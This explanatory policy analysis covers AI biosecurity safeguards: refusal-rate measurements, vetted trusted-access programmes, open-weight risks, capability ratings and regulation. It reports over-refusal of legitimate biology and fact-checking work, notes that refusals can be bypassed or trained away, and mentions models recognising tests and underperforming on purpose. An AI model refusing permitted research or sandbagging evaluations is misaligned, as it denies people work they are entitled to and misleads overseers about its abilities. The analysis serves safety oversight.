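Decreases in refusals matter more for security than increases. A system card describes the safeguards at about the time of release, and GPT-5.5's refusal score fell by 15 points between two runs a few weeks apart. A developer may have good reason to relax a safeguard, such as finding that it blocked too much. But a regulator or hospital relying on the published result would not know that it was out of date.

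### What it costs to refuse too much

Safeguards can interrupt legitimate work. In one small example, AI refusals interrupted the fact-checking of Turner's biosecurity review. Turner had to check the whole review by hand and warned readers that some mistakes might remain.

Those refusals had some basis, because the review discussed how people might evade safeguards and a classifier can't easily detect that such a passage comes from a survey of published research. But Turner was asking only whether the review matched its sources, not for new information. The refusals left a guide to biological risk less thoroughly checked without making anyone safer.

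Researchers who use AI every day have the same complaint. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who described the "daily experience" of using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration". LatchBio argues that models that refuse by default disrupt legitimate work and make biologists trust AI less. Refusals are especially disruptive for agents, because a refusal at one step can stop a long, otherwise harmless analysis.

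OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have agreements with OpenAI and adequate biosafety and security controls. For dual-use research, this is more promising than continually adjusting a classifier, because two people can send identical requests, and only information about who they are can distinguish them.

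### How organisations get GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has developed this idea furthest with GPT-Rosalind. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, states that an applicant needs a legitimate mission in or close to the life sciences, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research, and the ability to control who uses the model. OpenAI also verifies that non-government applicants are real businesses and runs compliance checks to screen out fraudulent or untraceable ones. Government bodies can apply through a separate route for approved work in areas such as public health and biodefence.

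After approval, the organisation must give access only to staff who need it, train them, guard against misuse by insiders, and revoke access for anyone who no longer needs it.

In return, its scientists get a model that OpenAI trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI also leaves out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its general models. The model itself should still refuse malicious requests for meaningful help making a biological weapon, and it keeps GPT-5.5's restrictions on cyberattacks.

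After granting access, OpenAI watches for misuse using automated classifiers, warning signs from accounts and organisations, information from customers and, in some cases, review by specialists. It looks for activity that doesn't fit the purpose it approved, so an organisation that described a cancer project could face questions about unrelated work on pathogens. OpenAI can ask for an explanation, narrow the access or withdraw it. By the time a reviewer notices a dangerous answer, however, the user already has it, so the arrangement depends heavily on the checks OpenAI makes before granting access.

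These organisations gain partly from fewer refusals rather than from more dangerous knowledge. OpenAI didn't specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology, and it scored 51.2% on SecureBio's virology questions, slightly below the general GPT-5.5's 53.7%. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did better on TroubleshootingBench, scoring 53.3% to 44.1%, though GPT-5.5's refusals could account for some of that gap.

At the April 2026 launch, OpenAI gave access only to qualified Enterprise customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* then announced access for selected US government bodies and allied partners, and free use for approved developers of defences against biological threats. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds systems that screen DNA orders, was an early participant. OpenAI also included the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which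 works to speed up the development of vaccines for epidemics.

In June, OpenAI opened a research preview to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). It also began offering an OpenAI-managed workspace to qualified organisations without an Enterprise account. The preview ended on 11 September, when GPT-Rosalind became generally available to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI had dropped the US-only restriction within about seven weeks of the model's first launch, but it kept the vetting.

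### Anthropic's and Google's arrangements

OpenAI built a separate biology model with looser refusals, whereas Anthropic mostly keeps the same models and changes the safeguards around them. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. The strongest of these models is available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. With this approach, Anthropic doesn't have to maintain a specialist model, and verified users benefit from each new general model. But it also has to rely more on the safeguards, since the model behind them may be the company's most capable.

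Anthropic treats discounted access separately from access to its stronger models. In August 2026 it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and nonprofit laboratories. Any researcher can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits for a project, subject to a biosecurity assessment. But the August offer limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models, because Fable blocked professional work in biology and drug development. Anthropic was working with the US government on a way for life scientists to use the stronger Mythos models, and had just enrolled the first participants.

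The evidence about Google concerns blocking requests more than vetting users. Marshall and colleagues note that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro reached a lower alert threshold, and Google took precautions with both models. In May 2026, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals in the BioTIER test came from the model itself. By July, almost all came from blocks in the surrounding system, and the refusal score had risen by 28 points with little effect on harmless questions. That is a good result for a general product, but such blocks stop legitimate virologists as readily as anyone else unless the developer can also identify them.

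### Insiders, stolen accounts and small laboratories

The most serious objection to trusted access is that an approved organisation can employ someone who means harm. This risk grows with the number of users. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning to misuse, the chance that at least one does is about 0.5% among 500 users and 39% among 50,000. OpenAI responds by requiring controls on insiders and watching for work outside the approved purpose. These measures should help against someone who suddenly changes subject, but they are weaker against a specialist whose harmful project resembles the approved one.

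Unauthorized people can also gain access to accounts. Marshall and colleagues list shared credentials, false identities, and the difficulty of verifying both identity and intent among the obstacles to giving verified researchers more freedom. Strong identity checks and prompt removal of former staff reduce the first two problems. Identity checks cannot establish intent, but a record of who asked what may deter people who know an investigator could trace their requests.

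The security requirements that protect against thieves and insiders favour rich institutions. A drug company already has administrators to manage access, but a three-person laboratory or a public hospital in a poor country may not. OpenAI's managed workspace and sponsored biodefence projects partly address this problem, as do Anthropic's free subscriptions, but the smallest groups still have to persuade a company that their oversight is good enough. OpenAI could show whether its process is fair by publishing the numbers of applications and acceptances by organisation size and country.

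A laboratory can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a cybersecurity concern. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The government later lifted the restrictions, but a foreign laboratory that had built its research around either model would have had to stop work or switch models in the meantime.

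These objections are good reasons to vet applicants carefully and expand access slowly. They are weaker reasons to abandon trusted access, because the alternatives are to refuse everyone help with dual-use research or to give it to everyone.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. When people download the weights, they run the model on computers the developer doesn't control, so the developer can't require a classifier, monitor accounts or decide who gets access. The trained refusals come with the weights, but the Forum warns that they may be less robust in downloadable models because further training can undo them. A developer that discovers a problem later can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have.

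Open-weight models also start with weaker refusals. The best one in the BioTIER study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the high-risk prompts. A higher refusal rate would help, since many people use these models as released, but it would not measure how altered versions respond.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open ones by around four months. It concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. This is largely right for abilities that open models already have, but too pessimistic about new ones, because a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare. The lead in biology may also be longer or shorter than the four-month lead in general ability.

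Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard for open models, because it leaves less knowledge for later training to restore. Refusal training hides knowledge that the model still has. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after training, but the Forum says its effects may be reversible with fairly modest effort. Marshall and colleagues recommend excluding everything in BioTIER's most dangerous tier from training data. That tier is narrow, so a successful filter would remove little ordinary biology.

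The Forum is more cautious about data filtering, because it is hard to find every dangerous document without also removing useful science, and a model may infer the missing knowledge from harmless material. When the Forum published its list in July 2025, all its members' safety frameworks mentioned trained refusals and automated monitoring, but only some mentioned data filtering.

BioTIER can't establish whether filtering works. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge might give a confident wrong answer, which would count as a failure to refuse even though it was useless. A better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, give both the same further training, and compare their scores on dangerous and ordinary biology. OpenAI did part of this before releasing gpt-oss, when it tried retraining the finished model to see what a malicious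 user could add.

Because filtering is imperfect and other developers may not do it, the Forum expects safeguards outside AI to matter more as these abilities spread. For example, a DNA supplier that screens orders and refuses to make a dangerous sequence stops the customer whichever model they used, including one they downloaded and altered.

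## Deciding on release and publishing the reasons

After assessing a model, a developer rates it and decides who may use it and with which safeguards. The evidence is usually mixed, so the rating depends on how the developer weighs it. GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because OpenAI published most of the scores behind its decision.

### From eight scores to one rating

OpenAI judged that Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for a High classification and none of the four for Critical. It therefore treated the model "precautionarily" as High, kept the matching safeguards, and concluded that it did not need to treat it as Critical.

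OpenAI's framework calls for an overall judgement and sets no fixed rule for combining test results. The way a developer combines them can matter as much as the scores. Suppose four tests err independently, and each has an 80% chance of flagging a model that has a dangerous ability and a 20% chance of wrongly flagging one that doesn't. A developer that acts when any one test flags the model will miss 0.2% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 59% of harmless ones. If it acts only when at least three tests flag the model, false alarms fall to about 3%, but it misses 18% of dangerous models. Real tests of similar skills tend to err together, so extra tests help less than this calculation implies.

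The rating also covers chemistry, although all eight tests are biological. OpenAI gives biology priority because the worst biological threats could do more harm, and it uses the biology results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry could therefore get too low a rating. This matters little for the High rating, which Astra has already reached, but it leaves a gap in the argument that Astra is not Critical.

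A precautionary High rating commits OpenAI to the same safeguards as a High rating it is certain of, but new evidence, such as further laboratory studies, could more easily reverse it. In Astra's case, OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

The trade-off resembles the one for blocking questions. If *L* is the expected loss from not safeguarding a model that has reached the threshold, and *C* is the loss from adding safeguards that aren't needed, the developer should add safeguards once the probability that the model has reached the threshold exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is 20 times *C*, that is about 5%.

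### Whether "not shown to be Critical" is enough

For the same reason, a developer shouldn't wait for proof that a model is Critical. Scores below the thresholds are evidence against a Critical rating, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often a Critical model would score below the threshold on all four tests.

For example, suppose a model had a 10% chance of being Critical before testing, and a model below Critical would fail all four tests 95% of the time. If a Critical model would fail all four 20% of the time, the failures reduce the chance that the model is Critical to about 2%. If a Critical model would fail all four 60% of the time, because the tests miss much of what matters, the chance falls only to about 7%. If *L* is 20 times *C*, the developer could reasonably decline to treat the model as Critical in the first case but not in the second, and nobody knows which case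 is closer to Astra's.

A needless Critical rating would disrupt OpenAI's work far more than a needless High one, because OpenAI would have to stop developing the model until it had specified adequate safeguards. If *L* were only five times *C*, the developer would not need to act until the probability reached 17%. This is a reasonable argument for demanding more evidence at Critical, but OpenAI doesn't make it in the system card. Its stated reason is that none of the four scores reached its threshold.

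OpenAI's account of bottlenecks offers some further support. The company hypothesises that a model would have to overcome several bottlenecks to reach Critical, including creative ideation and the design of new pathogens. If design is essential and Astra is bad at it, its other strengths cannot compensate. However, an expert or specialist software could supply the design instead.

OpenAI acted sooner on cybersecurity. Once it determined that Astra might reach the Critical level, it strengthened its internal safeguards and paused work that did not comply with them. The evidence was also stronger, since Astra later got a perfect score on a test of exploiting software flaws, although contamination may have inflated the result.

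GPT-6.2 Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity makes an error in its biological rating less dangerous. Mowshowitz would be more worried about the biological rating if the model weren't already Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI now encrypts saved versions of the model and isolates them more strictly, which should make the model harder to steal for any purpose. But these controls do little to stop a customer from misusing an ordinary account.

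OpenAI's conclusion about Astra is probably right, given the model's weak design scores and the poor ideas that experts later got from its successor. But the four scores alone don't justify the conclusion. OpenAI also has to judge how likely the tests are to miss a Critical model, and how much of that risk to accept.

### How the burden of proof changed

OpenAI rated o1 Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in December 2024. According to the o1 system card, the model could help experts, who already knew a great deal, plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI judged that o1 could not enable non-experts to create one, because this requires hands-on laboratory skills that a model could not replace. OpenAI's framework at the time barred the release of any model that still rated High after safeguards. The 2025 framework has no Medium level and allows the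 release of a High model with sufficient safeguards, so the old and new ratings aren't directly comparable.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg quote this explanation in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and ask how well AI labs' evaluations measure the danger that an amateur could develop a biological weapon.

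According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI first treated a launch as High for biology on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. The agent could carry out multi-step research, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but activated the associated safeguards as a precaution.

The decision to release o1 relied on a claim that models lacked certain abilities, while in the 2025 decisions developers acted on dangers they could not rule out. Active Site's laboratory trial later gave some support to the claim about hands-on skill, since models did not clearly help novices complete the core tasks. But the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, so a developer that requires itself to rule out a danger will keep its safeguards.

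Once a company's best model reaches a threshold, its cheaper models may soon follow. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol got the same rating in November. Mowshowitz notes that results on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly since GPT-6 Astra, but the rating did not change.

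A stable rating can hide changes in the safeguards. The GPT-6.2 models had the same rating as earlier models, but OpenAI found before release that the new models' refusals were easier to bypass. It responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models would refuse.

### The latest ratings for Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's current ratings distinguish CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which concern the rare expertise needed for new ones. Anthropic sometimes rates a model by comparing it with another. In July 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. It treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities and kept the ASL-3 protections it had used for an earlier Opus model. Comparing models saves work, but any mistake in the rating of Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5.

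On 1 September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating, "with some uncertainty". The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the assessment relied heavily on exercises with people. The newest automated test for CB-2 that its reviewers knew of dated from May. Exercises with people can reveal poor judgement that an automated score would miss, but outsiders can't easily repeat them.

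Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results of the exercise behind this decision. Participants used the model on a problem about either phages or rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants in the phage group and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth group said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.

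Graders estimated that submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for those made with Claude Opus 5.5. If participants used the full 16 hours, or two working days, Mythos 5.2 made them about 7.5 times faster. But these are estimates by graders and participants, and no group did the work unaided.

No submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model exaggerated the novelty of minor changes to existing work and cited papers that were only loosely relevant. The best submission came from a team of phage experts, which suggests that the model added to existing expertise more than it made up for missing expertise.

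The results on speed and feasibility therefore support different conclusions, and feasibility seems more relevant to CB-2. Someone who produces an unworkable plan in two days instead of 15 has gained little, unless they can use the time saved to improve it. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what result would have triggered the threshold. If a company doesn't specify this, it can publish a higher number each time and still decide that it isn't high enough.

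One rating can also lead to two releases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both releases use the same underlying model, but that only Fable, which has stronger safeguards, is available to everyone.

Google placed both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for biological and similar threats. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* separates the risk a model would pose without safeguards from the risk that remains with them, and Google then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Considering the risk without safeguards first is sensible, because otherwise good safeguards could make a dangerous ability hard to see.

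Google has also delayed a wide release. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the company withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Four weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another Gemini model as the company's strongest. Even a careful assessment of one model can soon stop applying to a company's strongest model.

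### What the companies publish

The table compares the biological evidence in four developers' documents. The xAI card dates from September 2025 and the other three from autumn 2026.

| Developer and model | Evidence described | Grounds for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Eight named tests with scores and thresholds, helpful-only results on three of them, and outside testing by SecureBio | Three of four High tests counted as above their thresholds, and none of four Critical tests |
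| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Exercises with people, including graders' estimates of the time needed without the model | A judgement that the model cannot yet replace rare experts |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Assessments against two capability levels, further tests, outside testing, and a section on deliberate underperformance | Whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | Tests of dual-use ability, potential for abuse and worrying tendencies | Tests combined with training to refuse dangerous requests |

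Outsiders can redo OpenAI's count from its scores and thresholds, though the thresholds for Critical are based mostly on expert opinion. Anthropic's exercise is closer to real research, but its results show less clearly how near the model was to the threshold.

The level of detail also varies between documents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important safety points about GPT-6 Astra's launch but omits the model's High rating for biology. The omission is understandable for a launch with a new Critical rating in cybersecurity, but a hospital or university that read only the overview wouldn't learn about the biology rating.

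Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as part of the biological assessment. They belong there because a model that recognises a test could underperform on purpose, making a low biology score misleading.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company tested a near-final version of the model. Late changes can affect how often a model refuses. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused far less than the version that replaced it. A developer that tests a near-final version should therefore repeat at least the refusal tests on the final one.

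Leading Chinese developers of open-weight models have published less about this subject. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological terrorism. The other four included the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. That finding is more than a year old, and xAI, also among the four, published a model card covering dual-use tests weeks later. The reasons for releasing an open-weight model are especially important because the developer can't recall it if the decision was wrong.

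### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce biological risks from general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers who publish a model's weights are not exempt from these duties, which have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

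A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies can choose another approach, but the Code still informs how the European Commission judges that approach, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers biological risk.

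METR (2025) wrote a template for companies that follow the Code. It covers identifying and analysing risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, checking that safeguards work, using qualified testing teams and outside assessors, and monitoring after release. Companies estimate when their models will reach higher tiers of risk and keep an up-to-date report on each model. The template also covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another one, the kind of comparison Anthropic made when it rated Opus 5.

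California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI uses similar figures in its Frontier Governance Framework.

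The US federal government has relied more on cooperation, with CAISI testing models under agreements with their developers. The Commerce Department restricted access to two Claude models in June 2026, but for cybersecurity reasons.

Neither the European nor the Californian law sets a test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The company makes that judgement first, and officials can then question how it did so. Companies can therefore replace worse tests with better ones, but two companies can also comply while accepting quite different levels of biological risk.

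### GovAI's criticisms and recommendations

In October 2026, GovAI identified three problems with how the European system handles biological risk. First, regulators can't easily compare evaluations, because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. For example, a regulator reading the table above would struggle to say whether a ProtocolQA score of 41% is more or less worrying than a feasibility score of 3 out of 10.

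GovAI's second criticism is that evaluations have mostly covered the public versions of models and have addressed trusted access less consistently. This is a serious gap because approved users often get a model with fewer refusals. OpenAI has begun to fill it. Its October addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 covers all four design tests for Critical and troubleshooting tests, and includes a section on access. Testing the model still can't show whether the vetting keeps out people who would misuse it.

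Regulators know little about how companies monitor new evidence of biological risk, pass it to decision-makers and respond to it, before or after release. A regulator might want developers to report changes like the falls in refusal scores that SecureBio measured after some releases.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five. Developers should evaluate the biological risks of trusted access, set up monitoring and incident reporting after release, and report how well their safeguards work and withstand attack. They should also link each capability threshold to a named response and report uplift in a standard format. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the EU's AI Office or a revised Code.

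Linking thresholds to responses would help most with the problem Mowshowitz raised. For example, a company could commit in advance to restricting a model to vetted organisations if independent graders gave any submission more than 5 out of 10 for feasibility. If it later decided that 5 was the wrong threshold, it would have to explain the change publicly.

Standard reporting is also worthwhile if regulators standardise the format more than the tests. OpenAI may retire two of its four High tests, and a rule requiring them would soon produce numbers of little use. A common format could require the details outsiders need to interpret any result, such as the baseline and the model version tested. Those details would stay useful when the tests changed.

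### What developers should keep secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of their evidence. If a developer published a test question about a failed experiment with a dangerous pathogen along with the answer, a reader could learn how to fix the experiment. Publishing the most capable model's best response to a dangerous request could do more harm. Withholding test questions also helps keep them out of training data.

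However, companies have reasons for secrecy besides preventing misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document that, Anthropic says, contains proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and analyses it was still refining. Only the second of these reasons concerns misuse, and readers can't tell which one explains a particular redaction unless the company labels it. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to describe and justify, as far as they safely can, any redactions in the documents it makes them publish, and to keep the full text for five years.

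Regulators and outside evaluators can also see material that the public shouldn't. A regulator might read the full questions and transcripts under secure conditions, then say publicly whether this material supports the rating. This would be slower than publishing everything, and the regulator would need staff who understand the biology.

Developers have much less reason to withhold the number of people in a study, the baseline or the threshold. Deciding whether to publish information about weak safeguards is harder, because it can direct attackers to a fault before the developer has fixed it. A short delay in publication usually solves this problem. SecureBio published GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.1% refusal rate after OpenAI had replaced the faulty version. By then the figure was of little use to an attacker but still useful to other evaluators.
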